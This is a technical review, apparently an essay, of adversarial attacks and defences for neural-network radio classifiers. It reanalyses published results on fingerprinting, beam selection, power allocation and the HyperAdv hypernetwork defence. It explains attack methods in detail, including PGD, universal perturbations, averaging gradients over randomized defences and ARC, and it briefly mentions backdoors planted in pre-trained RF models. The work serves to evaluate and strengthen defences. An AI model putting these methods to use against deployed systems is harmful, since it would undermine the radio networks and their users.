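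A four-way classifier with no option to reject must assign every signal to one of the four devices, so the attacker was bound to be identified as a legitimate device. A more informative test rejected every signal whose highest score was below 0.95. This stopped only 5.13% of the attacker's signals with one type of frame and 21.19% with the other (the text and the table are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which type).

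The study also reports a 95.96% success rate for replay, far above the 30% that Restuccia and colleagues measured, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Restuccia and colleagues counted a replay as successful only if the signal passed as the particular radio it came from. The newer study describes its attack as untargeted, but if passing as any legitimate radio counted as success, a classifier that cannot reject signals would give a rate of 100%. The 95.96% must therefore measure something narrower.

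Adversarial training, smoothing and purification all deal with small changes to a signal that the classifier would otherwise get right. None of them is designed for an intruder that transmits its own signal, so a defence could withstand every perturbation within its limit and still admit the intruder.

The frequency errors and I/Q imbalance that a network detects come from both the transmitter and the receiver. If a unit replaces a damaged receiver, every transmitter's fingerprint shifts away from the stored one, and engineers have to retest any defence tuned to the old fingerprints.

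### Perturbations against fingerprints

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (December 2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues studied crafted perturbations. Over five months, they recorded twenty LoRa devices, which are low-power radios used for sensors, in two groups of ten, with the receiver two metres away in an office. They used 36,000 packets from each device to train a convolutional network and two kinds of recurrent network, which process a signal step by step.

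| Attack | What the attacker knew | Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, any wrong identity | Network and data | −30 dB | Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 5.2% |
| PGD, one chosen identity | Network and data | −25 dB | 71.6% of packets received that identity |
| PGD, one chosen identity | Network and data | −5 dB | 98.9% received that identity |
| Universal perturbation | Neither the network nor its training data | −30 dB | 88.2% of packets misclassified |
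| Universal perturbation, practical test | Only the radio protocol | −18 dB | 81.7% misclassified |

In the practical test, the attacker had to train a surrogate of a different type on its own ten devices, then attack a network that identified the other ten. It also had to react to each packet as it arrived. A LoRa packet begins with eight identical preambles of about a millisecond each. The simulated attacker used two of them to synchronise, waited up to another millisecond, and perturbed what was left. Random noise of the same power caused hardly any errors.

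Universal perturbations never fooled more than about 90% of packets, because at high power they make the network assign every packet to the same device, and a tenth of the packets do come from that device. This limit doesn't stop an intruder, who needs only one accepted identity. Perturbations prepared from recordings made in August and September still worked on signals from the following December and January.

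Ma and colleagues added their perturbations directly to the network's input, a spectrogram processed to cancel out the channel, rather than transmitting them. Their power ratios therefore compare spectrogram values, and −30 dB here is not comparable with −23 dB on raw samples in the HyperAdv test. A real attacker would have to find a waveform that produces the right pattern after that processing. It is also puzzling that PGD's reported success rate is 96.2% at −54 dB, slightly higher than at −30 dB, where the perturbation had about 250 times the power.

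Some of this weakness may be impossible to remove. Suppose two transmitters send the same data and differ only in the balance between I and Q. In one transmitter they are equal, and in the other I is 0.5% too strong and Q is 0.5% too weak. The difference between the two signals has 0.005² of the signal's power, which is −46 dB relative to the signal. An attacker who can add a perturbation at −52 dB can move either signal to the point halfway between them. The receiver then gets the same waveform from both transmitters, and no classifier can identify both correctly.

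That perturbation has one eight-hundredth of the power allowed in the HyperAdv test. Listening for longer does not help, because averaging removes random noise but not a persistent perturbation. The attack would be harder in practice, because real transmitters differ in several ways at once, some of them larger, and the attacker would need a precise channel estimate. Even so, a fingerprint based on faint differences between transmitters can be robust only against perturbations fainter than those differences.

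Purification has the same limit. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) describes a network that rebuilds a waveform from a learned list of patterns. The network substantially weakened attacks on a modulation classifier, and clean signals could still be classified perfectly after rebuilding. A rebuilding error of −30 dB would be small enough for modulation classification, but it would be forty times as strong as the difference between the two transmitters in the example.

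### Tasks that produce a number or an action

*Multi-Modal Data-Enhanced Foundation Models for Prediction and Control in Wireless Networks* (Zhang, Farzanullah et al., 2026) divides network management into prediction, such as forecasting the state of a channel, and control, such as assigning power. Neither necessarily involves a class label that a model could get wrong. A channel estimate always contains some error, so the size of the error and its consequences are what matter.

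A receiver that estimates a channel with a single complex weight by averaging 64 pilot symbols at an SNR of 10 dB reduces the error from noise to −28 dB. Averaging does not reduce a perturbation aligned with the pilots, so an attacker who adds one at −23 dB shifts the estimate by the full −23 dB, an error three times as powerful as the one from noise. This error does no harm to QPSK or 16QAM, but it can push the outermost points of 256QAM over a decision boundary even if the data arrive without noise. Whether the attack succeeds therefore depends on what the radio does next with the estimate. The attack also involves no neural network, so replacing a neural estimator with a conventional one would not prevent it.

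Beam selection looks like classification, since a radio with several antennas picks one beam from a fixed list, the codebook, but some wrong choices lose far more received power than others. In a common type of codebook, a user midway between two beams receives the same power from either, so confusing them does no harm, while a user at the centre of one beam receives nothing from its neighbour. Robust accuracy would count both mistakes equally. Pacheco Huachaca, Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Foundation Models*, add that the best beam depends on the codebook and the antennas, so changing the equipment changes what the labels mean.

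In beam selection, unlike modulation classification, the radio can also defend against a wrong prediction by trying the suggested beams and measuring which one works. *Digital Twin-Assisted Explainable AI for Robust Beam Prediction in mmWave MIMO Systems* (2025) describes a system that tries several of the most likely beams to cope with noise. For abnormal or adversarial inputs, it adds a check that compares the network's internal response with its responses to labelled examples. The further the input lies from examples with the predicted label, the less weight the radio should give the prediction.

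The case study in *Trustworthy GenAI over 6G* (2025) covers an attack on Port-LLM and a defence called AED. Port-LLM is a language model adapted to control a fluid antenna, which can change the position, or port, at which it receives. The model predicts the best port from samples of the channel. The attacker perturbs those samples along the gradient, observes the model's loss and keeps adjusting the perturbation until accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. The study reports more stable performance with AED. But it defines the attacker's goal as a fall in port-prediction accuracy, which doesn't measure how much signal the antenna loses with each wrong port. If the second-best port is almost as good as the best, an attack could sharply reduce accuracy and barely affect the link.

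Power allocation shows how a bad decision can be worse than having no network. Suppose a radio divides its power between two channels that would give SNRs of 10 and 1 (as plain ratios) if each received all of it. The capacity is

log₂(1 + 10p) + log₂(1 + (1 − p))

where p is the share for the better channel.

| Decision | Share for the better channel | Capacity, bits per second per hertz |
|---|---|---|
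| Best division | 95% | 3.46 |
| Equal division, no network | 50% | 3.17 |
| Attacker swaps the two channels | 5% | 1.55 |

The network gains 9% over an equal division when it works and loses half when the attacker controls its input. Keeping p between 40% and 95% would preserve the best division and bound the damage, even from attacks the designers did not foresee. This limit needs almost no computation but is specific to this task.

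The damage can also spread beyond one decision. Adesina and colleagues describe attackers who aim to reduce the throughput a network can sustain before its packet queues keep growing. Measuring that effect requires simulating or testing the whole network over time.

### Shared foundation models

A wireless foundation model is one large network, trained mostly on unlabelled radio data, that engineers adapt to many tasks. Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues write the shared backbone as f, which turns the signal x into a list of numbers z = f(x). A small network for each task t, called a head, then turns z into an answer φ_t(z).

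In principle, this allows one defence to serve many tasks. Suppose a perturbation of length ‖δ‖ moves z by at most K·‖δ‖, and task t can tolerate a movement of m_t before its answer becomes unacceptable. Then every task is safe as long as

K · ‖δ‖ < the smallest m_t

Engineers could reduce K once, by training the backbone to resist perturbations. Smoothing would also take less computation, because the heads would share most of the work on each noisy copy. *Large Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) claims that one model for several tasks saves storage and computation even without a defence. *Large Language Models for Wireless Communications* (2025) cautions that general-purpose language models are too large and slow for urgent radio tasks, and recommends compact models trained for wireless use.

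The inequality also shows the weakness of this approach. The most sensitive task sets the requirement for all of them, and a perturbation that moves z far enough can disrupt every head at once. Khan, Al Sbeihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Wireless Foundation Models for AI-Native 6G Networks*, warn that flaws in a shared backbone can spread to communication, sensing and localisation. This is plausible but remains conjecture for radio. Judging by their titles, the works they cite cover the security of machine learning in general and of deep learning in wireless communications, not attacks on a wireless foundation model.

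The direct evidence comes from images. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that a single perturbation computed without knowledge of the tasks harmed classification, retrieval, captioning, segmentation and depth estimation. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) both assume an attacker who downloads a public backbone and knows nothing about the tasks built on it. A military backbone would not be public, but every captured radio would contain a copy.

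The nearest evidence from radio is *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025), which studies backdoors, hidden responses that an attacker plants in a model before others adapt it. It supports the idea that a fault in a shared model can reach its users, but planting a backdoor is a different attack from computing a perturbation against a model that has not been tampered with.

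Protecting the backbone may also not protect every task equally, because a backbone helps some tasks more than others even without an attack. In one example from Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues, a frozen backbone with a simple head detected interference 96.40% of the time but identified its type only 58.25% of the time. Light fine-tuning raised these rates to 99.60% and 66.93%. In another example, a training method reduced positioning errors by 22% but improved beam selection by only 1%.

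Pacheco Huachaca and colleagues also found no multi-task study that separates the contribution of the shared representation from that of the task-specific heads. Without such a study, it is unclear how much a hardened backbone would protect each task. An experiment could settle much of this by computing one perturbation against the backbone, measuring the damage to every head, and then repeating the test with a hardened backbone and with separate networks of the same total size.

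### A formal specification

A general defence needs one objective that covers all these tasks. Percentages, decibels and bits per second cannot be compared directly, so each task first needs a common score. One possibility is

Q_t = (result under attack − result of a fallback) / (clean result of the undefended network − result of the fallback)

for results where higher is better. The fallback is whatever the radio would do without the network, such as guessing or dividing power equally. A score of 1 means the attack has no effect, 0 means the network is no better than the fallback, and a negative score means the radio would do better to switch the network off.

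| Example | Score |
|---|---|
| Modulation classification, ordinary training, ten PGD steps | about 0 |
| Modulation classification, TRADES, ten PGD steps | 0.43 |
| Modulation classification, adversarial training, ten PGD steps | 0.51 |
| Power allocation with the channels swapped | −5.5 |

The first three scores use the HyperAdv results. The specification is then to choose the defended system D that will

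maximise min over t, h, r, φ of E[ Q_t(D, z) ], where z = h_L ∗ x + h_A ∗ φ + w

subject, for every task t, to

- clean loss ≤ κ_t
- delay ≤ τ_t
- energy per decision ≤ e_t

and, for the whole system, to memory ≤ M.

Here h stands for the pair of channels h_L and h_A, r for the radio hardware, and φ for the attacker's transmission. E is the average over signals and noise. In an imitation attack, the legitimate signal x is absent. The minimum is taken after D is chosen, so the attacker always responds to the finished defence, and any valid test of this formula must be adaptive.

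Two of these sets need limits, or the problem has no useful solution. Some channels fade so deeply that nothing arrives, so the minimum over all channels would describe an unusable link. Using a percentile, such as the result on the worst tenth of channels, avoids this. An attacker with unlimited power can jam any receiver. A sensible upper limit is the power at which plain noise does as much damage as the perturbation, because beyond it the attacker gains nothing from knowing about the network.

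| Term | Measurable test | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks t | At least one each of classification, fingerprinting with unknown devices, estimation and control | Q_t, plus the task's own unit: % correct, % of strangers accepted and of friends rejected, dB of error, or bits per second per hertz lost |
| Channels h | Recordings from places, speeds and days absent from training | Q_t for each, and for the worst tenth |
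| Hardware r | Transmitters and receivers absent from training, and the final chip at its final precision | Q_t for each receiver and chip |
| Attacks φ | Adaptive PGD on the whole system, universal and surrogate-based perturbations, replay and imitation | Q_t against perturbation-to-signal ratio in dB, with the number of steps and queries |
| Feasibility of φ | Transmission over the air with separate clocks | Attacker's power in watts, timing error in samples, bit error rate of any message that must survive |
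| Clean loss κ | The same signals with and without the defence, at each SNR | Percentage points, or the task's own unit |
| Delay τ | Time from the last sample to the final answer, with and without an attack | Median and 99.9th percentile in µs or ms, and decisions per second |
| Energy e | Measurement at the power supply, radio included | mJ per decision, and average watts |
| Memory M | All models, lists and stored training data | Megabytes |

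Testing a model with an attack gives a lower bound on its worst-case error, while a certificate gives an upper bound, usually for much weaker perturbations. Reporting both gives a range that contains the true worst-case error for the perturbations both cover.

A general defence would need a large number of tests. Showing with 95% confidence that a network accepts fewer than 1% of unknown transmitters takes 299 independent attempts with no acceptances. Four tasks, five kinds of channel, three receivers and six attacks make 360 combinations, or about 108,000 attempts at that standard. Computers can run many of these on recorded signals in minutes, but neighbouring windows from one recording are not independent, so collecting enough separate recordings would take longer.

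### Who would set the limits

The limits κ, τ, e and M depend on the mission, so the people who use the radios have to set them. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA set up GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to develop defences against broad classes of attack and ways to test those defences. A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to test battlefield AI by attacking it as an opponent would. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge.

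Common terms and skilled test teams would make results easier to compare, but a designer would still not know how much clean accuracy a vehicle crew can give up or how many unknown devices a network may admit. The civilian literature does not set these limits either. Khan and colleagues list suitable measures for wireless foundation models, including bit error rate, estimation error, delay, memory and energy, but give no thresholds for acceptable performance. They also report that standardised evaluation protocols are limited and that each study uses its own data, channels and settings.

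### Terms that conflict

A radio that uses only its fallbacks meets every limit on delay, energy and memory and scores zero on every task, but it loses the networks' gains on clean signals. The difficulty is scoring above zero on all tasks at once while losing little performance on clean signals.

A general defence cannot always meet a single perturbation limit set for every task. If two transmitters differ by only −46 dB, no fingerprinting network, whatever its size or training, can reliably tell them apart under a perfectly delivered perturbation at −23 dB. A modulation classifier can still be accurate at that level. The specification therefore needs a separate limit for each task, so a general defence cannot guarantee the same protection for all of them.

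Purification for one task can destroy the information another needs. A receiver could send the cleaned signal to the modulation classifier and the original samples to the fingerprinting network. Both would then have usable inputs, but the purifier would not protect the fingerprinting network. A separate defence for that network would use more energy and memory.

When a defence rejects suspicious inputs, raising its confidence threshold keeps out more intruders but also rejects more legitimate users. An attacker who cannot get in might exploit this by perturbing friendly transmissions until the network refuses them. The table therefore requires both error rates, measured at the same threshold.

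Fallbacks also take time. If a radio normally tries four beams but searches all 64 when an input looks abnormal, the full search takes sixteen times as long. An attacker can trigger the full search repeatedly, so a defence that meets its delay limit on clean signals may exceed it under attack.

Some conflicts disappear if the system relies less on the network's answer. On a friendly link, cryptography can establish a radio's identity, and the fingerprint need only trigger an alarm when it does not match that identity. A monitor tracking an opponent's radios cannot use cryptography this way, because those radios will not authenticate themselves to it.

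## HyperAdv, a defence that changes its own weights

PGD refines a perturbation step by step against a network whose weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues designed HyperAdv, which they presented at the military communications conference MILCOM 2024, to remove that fixed target. The receiver switches at random to a different set of weights each time it classifies a signal, so a gradient computed on the previous set may no longer point in a harmful direction.

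### From a random context to a classifier

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, called the target network. HyperAdv's target network has six convolutional layers and about 0.4 million weights. The plain network in the earlier comparison with adversarial training and TRADES has the same design, but its weights are fixed.

The hypernetwork's input is called a context. Zhang and colleagues draw eight contexts at random before training and keep them from then on. Context i consists of two lists, γᵢ and βᵢ, each with one number between −1 and 1 for every modulation scheme. To classify a signal x, the receiver

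1. picks one of the eight contexts at random,
2. feeds it to the hypernetwork, which outputs a set of weights Wᵢ,
3. runs the target network with those weights to get 24 raw scores, y = f(Wᵢ, x), and
4. rescales the scores to y′ = γᵢ ⊙ y + βᵢ, where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

The classifier outputs the scheme with the highest rescaled score. Some earlier hypernetwork defences chose the context based on properties of the input. HyperAdv chooses it independently of the signal, so an attacker cannot influence the choice by altering what the receiver picks up.

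The rescaling is meant to keep the eight classifiers different. Without it, the hypernetwork could learn to ignore the context and output the same weights every time. Suppose the correct scheme should have a final score of 4. The target network has to output 8 if the scale is 0.5 and there is no shift, but −4.75 if the scale is −0.8 and the shift is 0.2, so its weights must differ between contexts.

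But different weights do not guarantee different gradients. Because the target network's last layer is linear, the hypernetwork could leave all six convolutional layers unchanged and undo the rescaling in the last layer, by dividing its weights by γᵢ and correcting its offsets. The eight classifiers would then give identical final scores, so a perturbation that fooled one would fool them all. Random switching did better than a fixed context in the published results, so this did not happen. Zhang and colleagues credit the rescaling with much of the diversity, but they give no results for a version without it.

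### Training eight classifiers at once

In each round of training, the hypernetwork generates all eight sets of weights, and all eight classifiers process the same signals. Training minimises their average loss:

L = (1/8) Σᵢ Lᵢ

where Lᵢ is the loss of classifier i after rescaling. Lᵢ can be the ordinary loss, or the loss used in adversarial training or TRADES, so HyperAdv can be combined with either.

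A hypernetwork can become much larger than the network whose weights it generates. In the first version, the teacher, 256 hidden units feed every weight of the target network, which works out to about 100 million parameters. The student has 56 hidden units in eight groups, and each generated weight depends on only one group, which reduces the total to 3.1 million. Training the student directly gave poor accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues first trained it to reproduce the weights that the teacher generates, then for one more pass on the signals.

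Eight separate classifiers would also need about 3.1 million weights, since the target network has 388,376. Because the contexts never change, the eight sets of weights don't change either. A radio could compute them once, store them and run without the hypernetwork in the field. HyperAdv is therefore, in effect, eight fixed classifiers with a random choice between them. A hypernetwork could generate many more classifiers from new contexts, but Zhang and colleagues did not test any beyond the original eight.

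### The published results

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using the eight classifiers. The random version is HyperAdv as they propose it. The fixed version always uses the same context. The averaging version runs all eight classifiers and averages their rescaled scores. The attack used ten PGD steps and could change each I and Q value by at most 0.05. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

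| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 94.20% / 3.72% | 66.28% / 50.42% | 87.55% / 43.16% |
| HyperAdv, random context | 95.20% / 45.02% | 74.01% / 63.98% | 90.37% / 60.92% |
| HyperAdv, fixed context | 95.11% / 23.70% | 72.74% / 50.10% | 91.27% / 43.08% |
| HyperAdv, average of all eight | 96.34% / 27.88% | 78.36% / 61.34% | 92.79% / 49.50% |

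With ordinary training, the random version gains 41 points of accuracy under attack and loses none on clean signals. With either adversarial training or TRADES, it also improves accuracy on clean signals. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of perturbations that eight classifiers supply during training.

The paper's abstract gives a larger gain of 48 points, measured under a shorter attack of five PGD steps, where HyperAdv reached 56.30% and the plain network 8.54%. More steps reduce the advantage, probably because the perturbation adds up steps taken against different weights. At each step the attacker knows the weights in use and follows their gradient, and then the weights change, so a longer attack takes in more of the eight classifiers. The second column below is a calculation that assumes a fresh random context at every step.

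| PGD steps | Different classifiers met, on average | HyperAdv, ordinary training | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.9 | 56.30% | 8.54% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 45.02% | 3.72% |
| 15 | 6.9 | 36.62% | Not given |
| 40 | 8.0 | 27.74% | About 4% |

A five-step attack typically encounters only half of the classifiers that it must fool. By 40 steps, HyperAdv's gain has halved to 24 points. With adversarial training, its advantage over the plain network shrinks more slowly, from 15.5 points at five steps to 13.6 at ten and an average of 11.1 between 15 and 40. With TRADES, the advantage falls from 22.0 to 17.8 and then to an average of 12.3 over the same step counts.

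Accuracy under the 40-step attack is roughly half that under the five-step attack, although Zhang and colleagues conclude from the 40-step result that extra computation barely weakens the defence. Forty steps is also a short attack by the standards of image research. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran attacks of between 100 and 10,000 steps.

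### Averaging over the randomness

Defences that rely on random choices have a poor record. If a classifier f_r depends on a random choice r, a gradient computed for one value of r is an unreliable guide to the others. The attacker can instead average over many choices:

∇ₓ E_r[ L(f_r(x), y) ] ≈ (1/n) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f_rⱼ(x), y)

In this method, called expectation over transformation, the attacker looks for a perturbation that works against most of the classifiers the defender might draw. The attacker needs to know how the defender draws a classifier, but not which one the defender draws.

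Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven seemed strong because their gradients misled the attack. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly. One of the six switched off neurons at random, and averaging ten gradients per attack step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible. Averaging gradients also reduced its accuracy to 0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

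Researchers then began to test their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) weakened all thirteen published defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested against adaptive attacks. One was a method by Pang and colleagues (2019) for training diverse ensembles, from a paper that Zhang and colleagues cite to explain why plain ensembles are vulnerable. Its failure shows that diversity can seem more protective than it is, though HyperAdv may not fail in the same way because it encourages diversity differently.

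Averaging is unusually easy against HyperAdv. There are only eight possible draws, so the attacker can compute the average exactly:

g = (1/8) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L( γᵢ ⊙ f(Wᵢ, x) + βᵢ, y )

Each step then takes eight gradient computations instead of one. Zhang and colleagues did not report this attack on the random version. Their white-box attacker knows the weights in use at each step but apparently never uses the other seven sets. A real attacker with a captured radio would have all eight and could work on a private copy, where the weights change only when the attacker chooses. Random switching directly disrupts only an attacker who computes each step on the weights the receiver is using at that moment, which is hardly possible with a distant receiver.

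### What the averaging version implies

The closest published substitute for the missing test is the attack on the averaging version, where gradients pass through all eight classifiers. The table compares each version's gain over a plain network trained the same way, under a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training | Gain of the random version | Gain of the averaging version | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
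| Ordinary | 41.3 points | 24.2 points | 58% |
| Adversarial training | 13.6 points | 10.9 points | 81% |
| TRADES | 17.8 points | 6.3 points | 36% |

With ordinary training, the averaging version is only 27.88% accurate under attack. The random version has almost the same accuracy, 27.74%, after 40 attack steps, by which time the attack has normally been run against every classifier. The match may be partly coincidence, but it suggests that much of the random version's 45.02% accuracy at ten steps came from stopping the attack too early. With adversarial training, the averaging version is 61.34% accurate under attack, so most of the gain in that case seems to be real.

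These are inferences about the random version, because averaging eight answers differs from picking one. If a perturbation fools five of the eight classifiers, the averaging version will usually be wrong, while the random version will still be right three times in eight. If it fools three, the averaging version will usually be right, while the random version will be wrong three times in eight. A proper averaged attack on the random version could therefore leave it more or less accurate than the averaging version.

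The averaging version may be the more useful defence. With TRADES, it reaches 92.79% accuracy on clean signals, 1.4 points below the undefended network, and 49.50% under attack. By the earlier break-even formula, it outperforms the undefended network once attackers perturb more than about 3% of signals, compared with 14% for TRADES alone. Its test results are also less open to doubt because it involves no randomness. However, it runs eight classifiers on every signal. Zhang and colleagues did not compare it with eight separately trained networks or with one plain network of 3.1 million weights. A fair comparison would include one of these, since size alone may make a model more robust.

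With ordinary training and a fixed context, HyperAdv has no randomness, yet its accuracy under attack is 23.70%, compared with 3.72% for the plain network. The reason is unclear. Zhang and colleagues credit the diversity of the training, but the rescaled scores may instead give PGD poor gradients, so that the attack misses perturbations that would fool the network. With adversarial training or TRADES, the fixed version does no better than the plain network.

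Athalye and colleagues list several signs of misleading gradients. For example, perturbations computed on another model may work better than ones computed on the network itself, or accuracy may stay above zero even when the perturbation can be any size. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose random defences now have to check for such signs. Passing these checks proves little by itself, though. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that the checklist does not catch every case. The HyperAdv paper varies the number of steps but not the size of the perturbation, and it does not test perturbations computed on another model.

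### When averaging is too weak

An averaged attack could also make HyperAdv look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) studied defences that, like HyperAdv, pick one classifier at random from a small set. They proved that for linear classifiers, PGD with averaged gradients can fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists.

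An invented example shows why. A signal is represented as a point whose two coordinates are both 0.9. Classifier A is right as long as the first coordinate is positive, and classifier B is right as long as the second is. The attacker may move the point by a distance of 1. Moving it along the first axis lowers the first coordinate to −0.1 and fools A, so a defence that picks A or B at random is wrong half the time. The averaged gradient points diagonally, and moving the point in that direction lowers both coordinates to about 0.19, which fools neither classifier.

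Dbouk and Shanbhag therefore built an attack called ARC, which adjusts the perturbation to fool each classifier in turn and keeps each change only if the average accuracy of the whole set doesn't rise. An earlier random ensemble had seemed about 15% more robust than a single adversarially trained network, but under ARC it was less robust. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), reports that a revised version of ARC also measured the weakness of such ensembles better than averaged attacks did.

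This matters for HyperAdv because its training is designed to push the classifiers' gradients apart, and Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that dissimilar gradients can make an averaged attack overstate a defence's robustness. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute HyperAdv's strength to a jagged loss surface, on which an attack across several of the classifiers gets stuck at an ineffective point. If so, there may be effective perturbations that PGD cannot find but a better search method could.

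Randomness can help in principle because the receiver draws its classifier after the attacker has committed to a perturbation. Work on random ensembles began with a game-theoretic argument that a random classifier can beat any fixed one against such an attacker. Researchers disagree about how much of the measured gain comes from this effect and how much comes from testing against weak attacks.

Liu and Wei tried to separate genuine robustness from the effect of randomness in image purifiers based on diffusion models. In their tests on small images, accuracy was 71.9% under plain PGD, 59.3% when the attack averaged over the randomness, and 23.7% when the attacker knew the exact random numbers in advance. They count only the last figure as genuine robustness.

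HyperAdv's fixed version is equivalent to that last test. By this standard, random weights add nothing to adversarial training or TRADES. The standard seems too strict for radio, where an attacker would have to predict the receiver's random choice. With eight contexts, a guess is right one time in eight. An attacker who had taken apart a captured radio might do better if its random number generator were predictable.

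The missing tests would not take long. Zhang and colleagues have released their code and trained networks. Attacking 10,000 signals with 100 averaged steps would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a data-centre GPU should finish in less than an hour.

### Whether the attacker runs out of time

Zhang and colleagues also argue that HyperAdv protects a radio by making attacks slower. PGD, limited to 40 steps, needed an average of 3.31 steps against the plain network and 13.53 against HyperAdv. Adding HyperAdv to adversarial training raised the average only from 19.83 to 22.66, and adding it to TRADES raised it only from 17.64 to 21.01.

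These averages probably reflect failed attacks more than slow ones. The plain adversarially trained network resists about half of all attacks, and its average of 19.83 steps is about half of 40, as expected if every failed attack counts as 40 steps. If HyperAdv with ordinary training resists 27.74% of attacks, failed attacks alone contribute 11.1 of its 13.53 steps. The successful attacks would then have averaged only three or four steps.

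Even if we accept the averages, the delay matters only in some conditions. By calculation, the target network needs about 32 million multiplications per window, and each PGD step needs about twice that. On a chip that performs 1,000 multiplications per cycle at 250 MHz, the average attack takes 0.8 ms against the plain network and 3.5 ms against HyperAdv. At one million samples per second a window lasts 1 ms, so the attack would finish within the window against the plain network but not against HyperAdv. At 20 million samples per second a window lasts 51 µs, and the attack is far too slow even against the plain network.

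Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They write that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Some time limits in radio are real, because a third party perturbing a live signal has to respond before it ends. But a sender hiding from an eavesdropper knows its own message and can compute the perturbations hours before transmitting.

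A third party can prepare too, with a universal perturbation that works on many signals. To include HyperAdv, the attacker would maximise the loss over M recorded signals and all eight classifiers:

max_δ (1/8M) Σₘ Σᵢ L( γᵢ ⊙ f(Wᵢ, xₘ + δ) + βᵢ, yₘ )

This takes at most eight times as much computation as preparing a perturbation for one network, and the attacker does all of it before the mission. During the mission the attacker only has to play back a stored waveform, however often the receiver changes its weights. Sandler and colleagues sent such perturbations between real radios. Owfi and colleagues describe a kind that takes even less computation to prepare, because its direction comes from the main pattern of variation in a set of examples.

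HyperAdv may still weaken a universal perturbation, since one waveform has to fool eight different classifiers across many signals. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Any protection would come from the differences between the classifiers, not from the attacker's lack of time.

### What HyperAdv costs the defender

Zhang and colleagues reject other defences for losing clean accuracy or taking too long. HyperAdv with ordinary training meets their requirement on clean accuracy, at 95.20%. The version with adversarial training has the highest accuracy under attack, but its clean accuracy is 74.01%, 20 points below the undefended network, so it does not meet the requirement they apply to other defences.

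Zhang and colleagues did not measure the receiver's delay or energy use. In the slides for their talk, they list both as future work, along with real-world tests. The estimates below use the same assumed chip as above.

| | Multiplications per signal | Time | Weights to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 32 million | 0.13 ms | 0.4 million |
| HyperAdv, weights generated each time | 35 million | 0.14 ms | 3.1 million |
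| HyperAdv, eight stored sets | 32 million | 0.13 ms | 3.1 million |
| Average of all eight | 255 million | 1.0 ms | 3.1 million |

The random version therefore adds little arithmetic, but it needs more memory and has to load weights more often. At two bytes per weight, the eight sets take up 6.2 megabytes. Switching sets for every window means loading 0.8 megabytes each time, or about 6 gigabytes per second if the chip is always busy. A receiver could instead keep one set for many windows, as long as the attacker can't find out which set is in use and react before it changes. The fastest FPGA designs build the weights into the circuitry, so they would need eight circuits.

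The averaging version takes about 1 ms, slightly less than the estimate for Liu and colleagues' denoiser on the same chip, and fits easily within a SINCGARS hop. If tactical radios can tolerate that delay, their time limits are less strict than the argument against purification assumes.

The evidence for HyperAdv also covers only one task, one dataset, signals above about 10 dB, and one perturbation limit. Zhang and colleagues chose a small limit because stronger perturbations might make the signal impossible to demodulate, although BPSK can tolerate far stronger ones. Nothing in the design would help a fingerprinting version reject unknown transmitters.

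### Later work on generated weights

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent test of HyperAdv. The closest later work, *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), uses a hypernetwork to generate several detectors that find other vehicles in laser scans. The defence is explicitly aimed at attackers who adapt to it.

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, extended the idea to cameras. The attacker places a printed patch on an object, such as a stop sign, to hide it from a car's detector. AdROD draws new random noise for each frame, so the number of possible detectors is practically unlimited. Its hypernetwork needs only about 10 million parameters because it generates small corrections to a trained detector. Generating every weight would have required 635 million.

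They also measured how much the changing weights contribute. The table gives the share of images in which the patch hid a stop sign.

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 72.8% |
| Changing weights only | 61.3% |
| Shuffled pixels only | 49.8% |
| Both | 19.5% |

Changing the weights, as HyperAdv does, did little by itself. The large improvement came from also shuffling the pixels within small blocks, in a different order for each detector, so the detectors no longer received the same patch. HyperAdv changes only the scores at the end of the network, and all eight classifiers receive the same perturbed signal. Reordering the samples differently for each classifier might help in radio too, though nobody seems to have tried it with generated weights.

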